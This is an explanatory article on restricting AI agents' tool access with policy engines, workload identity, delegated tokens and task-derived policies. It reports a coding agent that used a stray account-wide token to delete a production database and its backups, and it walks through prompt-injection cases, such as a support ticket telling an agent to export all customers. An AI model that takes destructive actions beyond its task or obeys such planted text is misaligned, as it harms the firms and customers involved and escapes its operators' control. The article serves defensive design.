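# Limiting what AI agents may access by purpose, with policy engines and short-lived tokens

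## What an agent's access consists of and how it is checked

An AI agent is a program in which a language model completes a task by choosing and calling outside tools. These tools can read a customer database, send email or delete files. The services behind them act on a call only if it carries a credential, which is data that proves permission. Access control for agents means deciding which calls a particular agent may make and giving it credentials for those calls. Agents often hold credentials that allow many more calls, because a broad credential is quicker to set up and rarely blocks a call the agent needs.

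PocketOS, whose software car rental firms use for reservations and payments, lost its production database this way on 24 April 2026. Its founder, Crane, reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the database and its volume-level backups. The agent had been doing routine work in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider, and that the deletion took about nine seconds. Railway restored the data, but the disruption lasted some 30 hours.

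According to Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine and sent it with the deletion command, and Railway's interface ran the command as it would have for any deployment script. Railway offers tokens that are limited to one project or even one environment within it, but this one covered the whole account, "the maximum access possible". PC Gamer's *Here we go again AI deletes entire company database and all backups* adds that the token had nothing to do with the agent's task. If the token had been limited to staging, the same command should have failed with an error.

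Besides the overly broad token, the older interface that the agent called lacked the 48-hour delay that Railway's dashboard applied to deletions. Railway's first repair was to add that delay to the older interface. Abdelwahab promised only to take another look at the token design, which had made the broadest token the easiest to create. Crane also published the agent's explanation that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but the access problem exists whether or not the account is true. Railway checked whether the token was valid, but nothing checked whether deleting a production volume was part of a routine job in staging.

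### Tool calls

A language model by itself only produces text. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how that text leads to action. The model receives descriptions of the available tools and outputs a structured request, called a tool call, that names a tool and its arguments. The surrounding program executes the request and returns the result to the model, where it can influence the next step. Calls that read data matter as much as calls that write it, because reading can expose data. Unlike a conventional program, which follows a fixed course against known resources, an agent chooses its calls as it runs, so nobody knows in advance what they will be.

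Many agents now find and call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface that Anthropic released in November 2024. Before that, developers had to write a separate connection for every data source, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024). Under the current specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the agent's client program requests a list of tools from a server, the model selects one, and the client sends the call. Since the 28 July release (Model Context Protocol, 2026), each call over the web also carries the tool's name in a header, which a gateway, a checkpoint between agents and their tools, can read without opening the message. The header can show that a call is meant to send an email, but the recipient's address is still inside the message.

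The protocol has spread fast. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) counts more than 5 billion downloads of its development kits, over 4.5 billion of them in the past year. Downloads are a loose measure of use because automated builds fetch the same package repeatedly. Calls are a better measure. *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) reports 98 times as many calls from ChatGPT users in August as in January, but does not give the number of calls in either month.

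Suppose a company's support staff use an agent with four tools: read_invoice, read_customer, send_email and export_customers. An employee asks for the status of customer C-104's open invoice. The agent also reads C-104's latest support ticket for background, and somebody has written into that ticket an instruction to export all customers to an outside address. The agent needs only one tool, perhaps two, to answer the employee, but it also has access to export_customers, which the ticket's author wants it to use.

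### What a token does and doesn't prove

An access token is a signed or registered credential that a service accepts as proof of permission. The common kind is the bearer token, which works for anyone who holds it. PocketOS's token was of this kind. A service that receives a bearer token can't tell whether it came from the intended agent or a thief, or whether the intended agent is following instructions from someone who shouldn't be directing it.

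Many tokens come from OAuth, a standard that lets a person authorize a program to act on their account at another service without giving it their password. After the person consents, an authorization server issues a token with scopes, which are named permissions such as files.read or email.send. Scopes are coarse. Surapani and colleagues point out that files.read does not specify which documents the task concerns, what the task is for, how many calls it should take or when it ends. In the support example, a scope for reading invoices would give access to every invoice in the company, even though the employee asked about only one. Newer extensions of OAuth can carry finer detail, but a request in ordinary language must first be turned into something a server can enforce, and Surapani and colleagues regard that step as unsolved.

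Authentication and authorization are often confused. The glossary in Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) defines "authenticate" as to verify the identity of whoever makes a request, and "authorize" as to grant access to certain information. A support agent can prove its identity and still not be authorized to export the customer list.

### Least privilege and complete mediation

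The same 1975 paper lists eight design principles for protection mechanisms. Computer security courses still teach from it, and Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, reprints the list for a course at UC San Diego. The principle of least privilege holds that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason was to limit the damage an accident or error can cause. They also wanted fewer privileged programs to audit after a misuse.

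An agent's job is whatever the last person asked for, so the least set of privileges it needs changes with every request. For a payroll program, by contrast, somebody can work out the job once and set the permissions to match. When people set an agent's permissions once for all possible requests, those permissions tend only to grow. Microsoft's security guidance on agents describes how this usually happens. A team gives an agent a broad read-only role because that is quick, the work expands to fixing the problems the agent finds, and the team adds write access without rethinking the role. Each of an agent's connections to email, files, tickets and code may also look harmless, yet together they may let it do things that no one approved. For example, taking export_customers away from the support agent would not be enough, because it could still use read_customer and send_email together to leak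 the same data one record at a time.

The companion principle is complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." It requires a reliable way to identify the source of each request. The principle also made Saltzer and Schroeder suspicious of checking once and reusing the remembered answer. If someone's authority changes, that answer is wrong until something updates it. An access token is usually such a remembered answer. A service that accepts a one-hour token on its signature alone may be relying on a decision made 59 minutes earlier, which is the basic argument for short lifetimes. Checking every request afresh would be safer, but it would slow every call.

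Another principle on the list, fail-safe defaults, matters to anyone who writes rules for agents. Under this principle, a system refuses access unless a rule permits it, so a mistake in the list of permissions tends to block legitimate work, and somebody complains. If the rules were instead a list of prohibitions, a mistake would let something through, quite possibly without anyone noticing.

### The confused deputy

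The PocketOS case involved no attacker, but the ticket in the support example is an attack, and its pattern is older than language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code, had special permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user wasn't allowed to write to that file, but the compiler was, so the operating system allowed the write and the billing records were lost.

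Hardy explains why the obvious fixes fail. The compiler can't refuse to write to all other directories, because users legitimately want output there, and refusing only the billing file would leave the other sensitive files beside it exposed. The underlying problem is that the compiler gets some authority from the user and some from its licence, and can't specify which it is using for a given write. The engineers added a command for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. A user who couldn't write to the billing file would then have had no capability for it to pass to the compiler. A token that opens only C-104's invoices borrows from this idea.

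The problem has come back with agents in more than one form. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists it among the attacks on MCP proxy servers, which pass requests on to other services. The support ticket is an example of prompt injection, in which text placed in content an agent reads makes it follow someone else's instructions. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling a screening model to approve it. In SQL injection, an older attack, a web form passes hostile text to a database, which runs it as a command. Programmers can prevent this because a database can keep commands and data apart, but a language model has no such separation and only predicts the next piece of text from everything so far.

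David C, who works at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy's compiler could be repaired, but training a model to prefer its operator's instructions, or marking which passages are data, lowers the odds of a successful injection and probably won't bring them to zero. Designers should therefore assume that an attacker may get direct use of all the agent's tools, and should limit those tools outside the model. David C passes on a simple rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The rule works rather well on the support ticket if C-104 wrote it, because the agent keeps access to C-104's own invoice, which the customer may see anyway, and loses the export. If the ticket came from an unknown sender, though, the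 agent would also lose the invoice and couldn't answer the employee.

### Roles and attributes

Most organisations will already have some form of role-based access control. An administrator attaches permissions to a role such as "support" and assigns people or programs to it. Roles are easy to understand and review, but they are too broad for this case because a support role that includes read_invoice allows it for every customer. A role for customer C-104 alone would work, but the company would then need one for each customer, and soon one for each combination of customer and task. Microsoft suggests defining roles by task, such as creating a draft ticket, which narrows what the agent can do but doesn't limit whose records it can act on.

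Attribute-based access control decides whether to allow a request based on facts about it: who is asking, what they want to do, which object it involves, and circumstances such as the time. A rule might permit read_invoice when the employee works in support, the invoice belongs to the customer named in the task, and the task is still open. The same rule works unchanged when a task names a different customer. The employee's role is still used, as one of the facts.

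The rule is only as reliable as the facts supplied to it, such as which customer the task names. If the model supplies that fact after reading the ticket, the ticket's author may be able to influence the decision. Surapani and colleagues treat models as "unreliable authorization subjects", so in practice the facts that matter most should come from somewhere the model cannot write.

### Deciding and enforcing

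In systems that work with attributes, a policy engine usually checks the facts of a request against written rules and returns a decision, and a separate enforcement point blocks or forwards the call accordingly. Standards documents call these the policy decision point and the policy enforcement point. Separating them lets a security team keep one set of rules for all four support tools and change those rules without touching the tools' code.

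It also creates a way to fail, because even a perfect decision has no effect on a route that has no enforcement point. Railway already had protections on its dashboard, but PocketOS's agent bypassed them by calling an older interface directly with a token from the disk. The gateway in front of an agent's tools has to be the only way to reach them, so the agent must not have access to any other usable credentials. Microsoft also says that each service behind the gateway should check permissions again on every call and not assume that they were checked upstream.

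Open Policy Agent (OPA) is a widely used policy engine, free and open source. The "agent" in its name does not refer to AI agents. FreeBSD's package description calls it "general-purpose". It separates policy decisions from the application's own logic, and people write its rules in a language called Rego. A program sends OPA a structured description of a request, and OPA evaluates the rules against it and returns the answer as data, which the program must then act on. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts open-source infrastructure projects, gave OPA its highest maturity status in 2021. *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces Open Policy Agent Graduation* (2021) names the most common uses as checking configuration changes and authorizing calls between programs. An agent's tool call is a call between programs, so OPA suits agents fairly well. Apple has since increased its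 investment in the project, and OPA's maintainers report no change to its governance or licence. OPA uses only the facts in the request and any data that its operators load, so it cannot take into account what the employee typed unless another component passes that on.

### One call from start to finish

With these parts in place, the request about C-104 could run as follows.

1. The employee signs in to the support application and types the question. The application records who is asking and starts a run of the agent under the agent's own identity.
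2. Before the model reads any ticket, the application writes down the task authority, the list of actions, resources and limits permitted for this task. Here it contains read_invoice for customer C-104 and nothing else.
3. The model reads the question and the ticket and proposes a tool call: read_invoice, customer C-104.
4. The gateway receives the call and holds it. It collects the facts: the agent, the employee, the declared purpose of the access, a label for how sensitive invoices are, and a risk score for the call.
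5. The policy engine, OPA in this case, compares the facts with the rules and returns "allow".
6. An authorization server issues an access token that covers C-104's invoices for a short time, and the gateway forwards the call with it.
7. The invoice service checks the token for itself and returns the record. The gateway logs the decision, and the agent tells the employee that the invoice is, say, eleven days overdue.

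Suppose the injection works and the model also proposes export_customers with the outside address. The call reaches the gateway like any other. The policy engine finds no such action in the task authority and returns "deny". The authorization server then issues no token, so the customer database never receives the request, whether or not the model notices that the ticket is hostile.

If the employee asks the agent to email C-104 about the invoice, the task requires send_email. A rule that checks only the tool's name would then let the ticket's author choose the recipient, so the policy also has to compare the address with the one on file for C-104. Even if the address matches, the message could contain something that C-104 should not see.

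## Establishing which agent is asking and for whom

Before the gateway in the C-104 example could apply its rules, it needed the agent's name and the employee's, and neither could come from the model. The employee's name comes from signing in. The agent's name is harder to establish, because many agents have no identity of their own. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are fixed secret strings that any program can present. If three agents share a key, the log can't show which of them exported the customer list, and cancelling the key stops all three.

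### What an identity record holds

An identity record is an agent's entry in its company's register. Surapani and colleagues propose many fields for it, starting with a unique identifier, an owner and an operator. The owner is the person who approves changes and answers for incidents, and the operator is the team or company that runs the agent and sets its policies. Other fields show which users, environments and tools the agent may work with, which model it runs on, which memory and documents it draws on, and whether it may start other agents.

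The tool list needs the most upkeep, because an agent can gain access to more systems without any change to its code. An agent approved to read a calendar might also have access to email and payments a year later. A tool's provider can also change what an existing tool does. Surapani and colleagues want every such change to require a new approval.

The record describes the agent as its operator configured it, not the underlying model or the running process. Otsuka and colleagues point out that two deployments of one model can behave differently, and that a single configured agent may run as thousands of processes at once. The log therefore also needs an identifier for each process. Without one, an investigator could trace a bad export to the support agent but not to the process that read C-104's ticket.

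Microsoft advises companies to keep an agent's identity stable and put time limits on its entitlements. The support agent would keep one identity for years, while its permission to read C-104's invoices would end with the task. A new identity for every task would split the agent's history across thousands of entries, too many for an owner to review. Surapani and colleagues keep an agent's record in their register even after the agent is retired. The register has four states (registered, active, suspended and retired), so a retired agent loses its access but its old log entries can still be traced to an owner.

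### Proving identity without a stored secret

A record is of little use if any program can claim its identifier. A password or API key would prove the claim, but the agent has to keep it somewhere, and PocketOS's agent found its token on a user's machine. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework For Everyone, removes the stored secret. It is a set of open specifications for identifying workloads, which are running programs, and SPIRE is the software that implements it. SPIRE checks facts about a process and then gives it a short-lived credential:

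1. An administrator chooses a name for the support agent, such as spiffe://company.example/support-agent, and lists the properties a process must have to receive it. For example, it must run from a certain container image (a packaged copy of the program) under a certain service account.
2. A SPIRE component on each machine proves the machine's identity to a central server, often with a document that the cloud provider has signed.
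3. The support agent starts and asks the component on its machine for a credential. It sends no password. The component asks the operating system which process is on the other end of the connection and looks up that process's properties.
4. If the properties match, the process receives a certificate or signed token that carries the name. The credential soon expires, and the process gets a new one the same way.

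The company still has to trust the operating system, the cloud provider and everyone who can edit the list of properties. Anyone who can start a process with the right image and account also gets the support agent's name.

Otsuka and colleagues describe a more basic limit: this kind of identity authenticates the container, not its content. When the model obeys the hostile ticket, it is still running in the same process with a valid credential. The SPIFFE credential alone therefore shouldn't give access to the invoice database. Surapani and colleagues would use it only to identify the agent when the agent requests a further credential, which the authorization server issues after considering the user, the policy and the proposed call.

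### Acting as itself, as the user or as a delegate

The company must also decide whose permissions count. Microsoft finds that teams consistently fail to settle whether an agent acts under its own identity, the user's or a mix of the two. The choice matters a great deal in the support example. Suppose the employee may use read_invoice, read_customer and send_email. The agent's record lists read_invoice and export_customers, which is included because the finance team uses the same agent for a monthly export.

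If the agent acts as itself, its token names only the agent, and each service applies the agent's permissions. That suits a nightly job that no user started. In the support case, it creates a confused deputy, because the agent is allowed to export customer records and the employee is not, so the ticket's instruction to export them succeeds.

Under impersonation, the agent presents a token that names only the employee. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) describes the impersonator as "indistinguishable" from the user within the rights that the token covers. The export now fails, but the agent can still leak customer records by email, and the log will attribute the leak to the employee. An authorization server can reduce the damage by limiting the token's scope and lifetime, but the log will be just as misleading.

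Impersonation can also cause harm without an attacker. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical text-only agent that logs in to a telemedicine portal with a physician's credentials. The portal treats the agent as a physician and sends it a case that includes a specialist's video. The agent can't process the video, so it bases its diagnosis on the text alone and adds a standard caveat, which the physician overlooks. If the login had identified the user as an agent, the portal could have requested a human review.

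Under delegation, the agent acts for the employee under its own name, and the token names both. South and colleagues say a service should be able to verify that an AI agent is calling, that it acts for a specific person, and that it has permission for the action.

### The subject and actor claims

Token exchange is the usual way to get such a token. The agent sends the authorization server a subject token, which represents the employee, and an actor token, which represents the agent. The support application received the first when the employee signed in. The agent's SPIFFE credential can serve as the second if the server accepts it. The server validates both, applies its policy and returns a new token, often a JSON Web Token (JWT), which is a signed set of named facts called claims. Apart from the issuer and the expiry time, the support agent's token could contain these:

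```
{
  "aud": "https://invoices.company.example",
  "sub": "employee@company.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://company.example/support-agent"
  },
  "scope": "read_invoice"
}
```

The subject claim, "sub", identifies the employee. The actor claim, "act", identifies the agent, and the audience claim, "aud", identifies the service that should accept the token. If the agent sends a subject token without an actor token, the result can only be impersonation.

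Jones and colleagues include two safeguards for the exchange. The employee's token can carry a "may_act" claim that names the agent allowed to act for that employee. The authorization server can also authenticate the program that requests the exchange. A server that skips this step lets anyone who steals the employee's token exchange it for other tokens.

Implementers sometimes swap the claims that identify the user and the agent. Red Hat cites RFC 8693 as the pattern for its demonstration of delegation on OpenShift, but its sample tokens put the agent in "sub" and the user, Alice, in "act". A service that follows the standard would treat Alice as acting for the agent. Either arrangement can work inside one company's system, but two systems with opposite arrangements would look up the wrong party's permissions when reading each other's tokens.

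### The intersection rule

Once a service knows both parties, it can allow only what both of them may do. In the notation of sets, with U for the user's permissions and A for the agent's:

- U = {read_invoice, read_customer, send_email}
- A = {read_invoice, export_customers}
- U ∩ A = {read_invoice}

The agent can't run the export because the employee lacks that permission. It can't read customer records or send email because its own record doesn't list those permissions. The hostile ticket can therefore no longer cause the export or the slower leak by email.

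Red Hat's demonstration applies this rule in OPA, with departments in place of tools. A user, Bob, belongs to Finance and Admin and can open three of five documents, one of them public. When he works through an agent cleared for Finance and Engineering, he can open only two, because the agent isn't cleared for Admin. An agent cleared for every department still can't show Bob the HR guidelines, because he can't open them himself. The agents carry no tokens and check no permissions, so a team can deploy the same program twice with different limits. The policy also refuses any request that has no user behind it, so a nightly job would need a separate rule.

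The rule can also block legitimate work. An employee who asks the agent to email C-104 gets a refusal, even though the employee has permission to send email. The company can add send_email to the agent's record, but then the agent can send email for every employee who has that permission. Each such addition moves the agent's list closer to including every permission that any employee has needed.

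A more serious problem is that the intersection is the same whatever the task. {read_invoice} isn't limited to C-104, so a request in a ticket for C-105's invoices would succeed. The rule restricts administrators least, because an administrator and a general-purpose agent share nearly all their permissions and intersecting them removes almost nothing. Neither the employee's role nor the agent's record changes when a new task begins, so no combination of the two can specify what the task needs. A third set of permissions, the task authority, is needed for that. The intersection is still useful as a ceiling. If someone added export_customers to the task authority by mistake, the call would still be blocked because the employee lacks that permission.

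### When one agent calls another

Agents increasingly hand parts of a task to other agents. Suppose the support agent asks a billing agent to explain C-104's invoice, and the billing agent's record lists B = {read_invoice, send_email}. The only permission all three parties have is read_invoice, so U ∩ A ∩ B = {read_invoice}. Each further intersection can remove permissions but not add any, so authority can't grow along the chain.

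That holds only if every party's limits reach the final check, and often they don't. If the billing agent calls the email service with only its own credential, the service applies B and sends the message. Surapani and colleagues describe a worse case. A user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the task was read-only. The finance agent has a valid credential for payments, so the payment goes through. The payment service authenticated its caller correctly, but it received no information showing that the user had authorized only a summary.

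Tokens issued under RFC 8693 can record the chain of agents. The billing agent exchanges the token it received for a new one, in which "act" names the billing agent and a nested "act" names the support agent. But RFC 8693 calls earlier actors "informational only" and forbids services to use them in access decisions. A service that obeys this rule and works from the names alone would intersect only the employee's permissions with the billing agent's. The result, U ∩ B, is {read_invoice, send_email}, which restores permission to send email even though the support agent never had it.

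The authorization server therefore has to narrow each token's access. At each exchange, it should give the new token no more access than the old one allowed and record the result in "scope", which the service may use to decide access. RFC 8693 permits a narrower token but doesn't require one, so narrowing depends on how each company configures its server. The support agent must also not share its original token, because that token stays valid after an exchange. Some newer kinds of token let the holder narrow them before passing them on.

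Red Hat instead has its policy engine intersect the permissions of the user and every agent in the chain. For example, Alice belongs to Engineering and Finance. Her request goes through an agent cleared for both and then through one cleared for Engineering and Admin, which leaves only Engineering. The result is right, but the method bases access decisions on earlier actors in the chain, which RFC 8693 forbids. A standard-compliant service outside Red Hat's system might not reach the same result.

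### Which standards were settled in late 2026

The main pieces exist for one user and one agent inside one company. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's core protocols, has published RFC 8693 as a Proposed Standard, the status at which companies commonly deploy its protocols. Otsuka and colleagues jointly rate SPIFFE and WIMSE, an IETF working group on workload identity across several systems, as ready for production, though SPIFFE covers only identity, not authorization. The rating seems too high for WIMSE. The IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)* listed seven documents from the group in June 2026, all of them drafts.

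*OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026) is a nearly finished standard for access across company boundaries. If an outside accounting firm holds the invoices, the company's authorization server issues a signed grant addressed to the firm's server. The firm's server checks the signature, identifies the employee and issues its own access token. Schwenkschuster and colleagues recommend addressing each grant to a single server, so that the firm can't present it to a third company. DeCock (2026) reported in August, in *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL*, that the IETF's steering group had approved the text, but in late October it was still waiting for the editor.

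The documents written specifically for agents were further behind. The most prominent, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), was written by people at companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta. It explains how to apply existing protocols to agents and defines no new ones. By September the WIMSE group had adopted it, which means the group had agreed to work on the text but not that the text was settled.

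Transaction tokens were also still a draft. DeCock describes them as short-lived signed tokens that accompany a request through a company's internal services and record who started it, for what purpose and with what parameters. They could address the loss of context between agents, and *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes adding separate fields for the acting agent and for whoever started it. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) argues that the existing specifications still lack a consistent way to represent delegated actors across different kinds of token. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) adds that these specifications were designed for a single trust domain and a small number of hops.

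The OAuth working group was receiving competing proposals faster than it could read them. Minutes of its June meeting (IETF, 2026) record 32 drafts on agents and delegation in six months, seven of them on the mechanics of delegation. One participant had used Claude to find and sort them. The US standards institute NIST was at an earlier stage. Its February concept paper on agent identity drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference session on NIST's next steps scheduled for 10 November. Until one of these efforts produces a standard way to represent a chain of agents, a company that needs one has to choose its own convention, as Red Hat did, and should expect to replace it.

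## Turning a task into a purpose that a policy can check

The employee and the support agent both have permission to call read_invoice for every customer, so only the task authority can limit the agent to C-104. A person or a program has to derive that authority from an ordinary sentence describing the task. South and colleagues divide this job into task scoping, which specifies the actions an agent may perform (here, read_invoice), and resource scoping, which specifies what it may perform them on (here, C-104's invoices). Research on database privacy started instead from the reason for a request.

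### Purposes attached to data

A billing department and a marketing department may both want a customer's address, and the customer may have agreed to only one of the two uses. Byun, Bertino and Li (2005), in *Purpose Based Access Control of Complex Data for Privacy Protection*, attach the acceptable reasons to the data itself. They arrange an organisation's purposes in a tree that runs from general to specific. The support company's tree might look like this:

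```
General
  Support
    Invoice-Query
    Complaint
  Finance
    Monthly-Report
    Debt-Collection
  Marketing
```

Each piece of data carries a list of allowed purposes and a list of prohibited ones, and each request carries one access purpose. Allowing a purpose also allows everything below it in the tree. Prohibiting a purpose also rules out everything below it and everything above it. In set notation, with AP for the access purpose, a request passes only if both of these hold:

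- AP ∈ the allowed purposes and their descendants
- AP ∉ the prohibited purposes, their descendants and their ancestors

Suppose C-104 is disputing a bill and the company has agreed not to try to collect the debt in the meantime. The company then marks C-104's invoices as allowed for Support and Finance and prohibited for Debt-Collection. A request for Invoice-Query passes because that purpose is under Support. A request for Monthly-Report also passes. Debt-Collection fails despite being under Finance, because a prohibition overrides a permission. Marketing fails because nothing allows it.

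A request that gives Finance as its purpose also fails, although Finance is on the allowed list, because Finance could include debt collection. The caller has to name a narrower purpose. Prohibitions near the top of the tree block many requests. If a privacy officer prohibits General, no request for the data can pass.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation makes the same idea a legal duty, called purpose limitation. Organisations must specify why they collect personal data and may not later process it in ways incompatible with those reasons. Deciding whether a new use is compatible takes legal judgement, so a request could pass the tree's test and still break the law.

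The tree doesn't stop the ticket's author from getting C-105's invoices, because Invoice-Query is a valid reason to read any customer's invoice. The request for C-105 would carry the same label as the request for C-104. A purpose is useful here only when the policy ties it to one task and that task's resources.

### Who may state the purpose

Byun and colleagues have users state their purpose with each request, and the system checks that the user's role permits that purpose. The permission can carry further conditions. In their example, members of an email marketing team may claim the purpose Service-Update only if their personnel record shows that they send service information. An administrator could also restrict that claim to business hours.

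The check establishes that someone is entitled to claim a purpose, but not that the claim is true. That may be enough with human staff, because a person who gives a false reason knows it and can be disciplined. An agent that has just read a hostile ticket may request the wrong customer's invoice and still output Invoice-Query as its purpose, because it always outputs that. *KAIJU* (2026), which describes a gate for agents' tool calls, compares letting a model set its own intent to "asking the model to approve its own actions". A purpose that the agent supplies at each call therefore shouldn't be grounds for access. It is still useful in a log, and a mismatch with the recorded task might be worth an alert.

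The operator can instead set the purpose when registering the agent. This works for an agent with one job, such as a nightly invoice report. The support agent also does the finance team's monthly export, so its registered purposes would have to cover both jobs, and the agent could again use the wider one when handling the ticket. Registering two agents would solve that problem but still wouldn't identify the customer.

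A reviewed task template identifies the customer. Somebody defines "invoice status" once, as read_invoice for one customer number, and a colleague reviews the definition. An employee then picks the template from a menu and enters the customer number, such as C-104. Templates are probably the best choice for requests that come in fifty times a day, because no model has to interpret anything. But they cover only the requests that somebody foresaw, and people use agents largely for other requests.

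For those, the user's own request is the most specific source available. Argus, the system in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026), takes authority only from the messages the user typed, which it stores in memory the agent cannot reach. The model's own replies don't count, because a model tends to repeat targets it has read in injected text. If replies could grant authority, an injected target could be approved just because the model mentioned it.

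### Permission to transfer, and permission to transfer $100 to Bob

A trusted request still has to be put in a form that a service can check, and the usual OAuth scope leaves out most of its details. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, use the request "transfer $100 from my account to Bob". The user specifies the amount and the recipient, but the bank can ask the user only whether the agent may make transfers. If the user agrees, the token works for any amount and any recipient, and it still works after Bob has been paid.

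A finer scope, such as permission to transfer up to $500, would still let the agent pay $499 when the user said $100. A separate scope for every combination of amount and recipient would be unmanageable, and some values aren't known yet when the user consents. For example, nobody can write "a quarter of my Citi balance" as a fixed number before the agent has looked up the balance. Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension, can carry exact amounts and recipients, but it has the same problem with values that depend on a later step.

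The bank could also ask the user to confirm every call. Sharma and colleagues expect users to turn on automatic approval instead, because they cannot practically check a stream of low-level calls.

### Checking a call against the user's sentence

The alternative that Sharma and colleagues propose is PAuth, in which the request itself is the authorization. Each service works out for itself which calls the request implies and accepts only those. With two banks, it runs as follows:

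1. The user signs the text of a request: if my Citi credit card balance is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from my Chase account. Both banks receive the signed text, so the agent can't alter it.
2. A language model at Chase translates the text into a short program in a restricted form of Python. The model receives only the request and descriptions of the tools, so text planted on a web page can't reach it. Nobody ever runs the program.
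3. Ordinary software extracts the parts of the program that determine Chase's transfer. The result, called a slice, states that the recipient is the Citi account, the amount is the Citi balance divided by four, and the balance must exceed $1,000.
4. The agent requests the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in an envelope, which is a signed record of the value and of the call that produced it.
5. The agent asks Chase to transfer $300 and attaches the envelope. Chase checks Citi's signature, confirms that 1,200 is more than 1,000, divides by four and compares the result and the recipient with the call.
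6. Both match, so Chase makes the transfer. If the agent had asked for $301, or for a different recipient, Chase would have asked the user about that exact transfer.

The method suits the support example well. If the employee asks the agent to email C-104 about the invoice, the slice for send_email would set the recipient to whatever address the customer database returns for C-104. The ticket's author couldn't change that address without access to the database.

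Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks, most of them adapted from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel and office work while exposed to planted text meant to divert them. They also made 634 calls that departed from the tasks by changing an amount or recipient, using another tool or skipping a condition. PAuth stopped all 634 and referred them to the user. With AgentDojo's original wording, 71 of the 100 tasks ran without any questions to the user. The other 29 left something out or pointed to a file. Sharma and colleagues rewrote those tasks to be explicit, and all 100 then ran.

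Two of the paper's authors checked the slices for all 100 tasks and found nothing missing or extra. Few systems have had such a direct test of the translation. However, the judges weren't independent, and the perfect score was for requests that people had already made unambiguous. The 71% is closer to what an office would see, and real requests may well be vaguer than a benchmark's.

Sharma and colleagues also argue that a mistranslation would do little harm. Everything is forbidden unless a rule permits it, so a wrong rule would mostly block good calls and would permit a hostile one only by an unlikely coincidence. This argument is convincing for random errors, but if the agent and the bank run similar models, both may misread a request in the same way, and the bank would then approve the agent's mistake.

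PAuth requires each service to have a language model and pay for its own translation, which cost an average of $0.002 to $0.038 per task in the tests. Each service also reads the user's whole request, including the parts that concern other companies. A company can put a trusted proxy in front of a service that doesn't support PAuth, but security then depends on the proxy, which holds the broad OAuth tokens.

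### Policies that a model writes

Two other systems do the translation on the agent's side, so the service behind the tool doesn't have to change. A model reads the request and writes a policy for that task, and ordinary software checks each tool call against the policy.

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) introduces the simpler one, Conseca. Its policy model receives the request and context that the developer has marked as trusted, such as the user's name, the list of email addresses and the names of folders. It never receives the contents of emails or files. For each tool, the model generates a policy that specifies whether the agent may use it, which arguments are acceptable and why, in words a person can review.

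In one example, Alice asks an agent to get her unread work emails and reply to any that are urgent. The resulting policy lets the agent send email from Alice to work.com addresses if the subject contains "urgent", and forbids it from deleting anything. This is much narrower than a general permission to send email, but still broader than the request, because the agent could write to a colleague who never emailed Alice.

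Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca, which writes a policy for each task, on 20 file and email tasks, using Gemini 1.5 Pro and running each task five times. The agent completed an average of 12.0 tasks with Conseca, 14.0 with no policy, 12.2 with a fixed policy that forbade only deletion, and none with a fixed policy that forbade all changes. To test security, they planted one email asking the agent to forward messages about urgent vulnerabilities to an employee. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except the one that told the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. A test with one planted email gives little evidence of how often the policies were correct, and Tsai and Bagdasarian call for data from real use to check them against.

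*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) also has a model write the first policy from the request, but lets the model revise it as the agent learns more. Suppose a user asks the agent to carry out the requests in Alice's email titled "TODOs for the week". The first policy allows the agent only to search for that email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's Slack account, so the agent now needs three more tools.

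A model first decides whether a call could justify changing the policy, without seeing what the call returned. If so, a model that does see the result proposes a new policy. An SMT solver, which is software that can decide whether one set of logical conditions implies another, then compares the new policy with the old one. The change takes effect automatically only if the old policy already allowed every call that the new one allows. Any other change needs approval.

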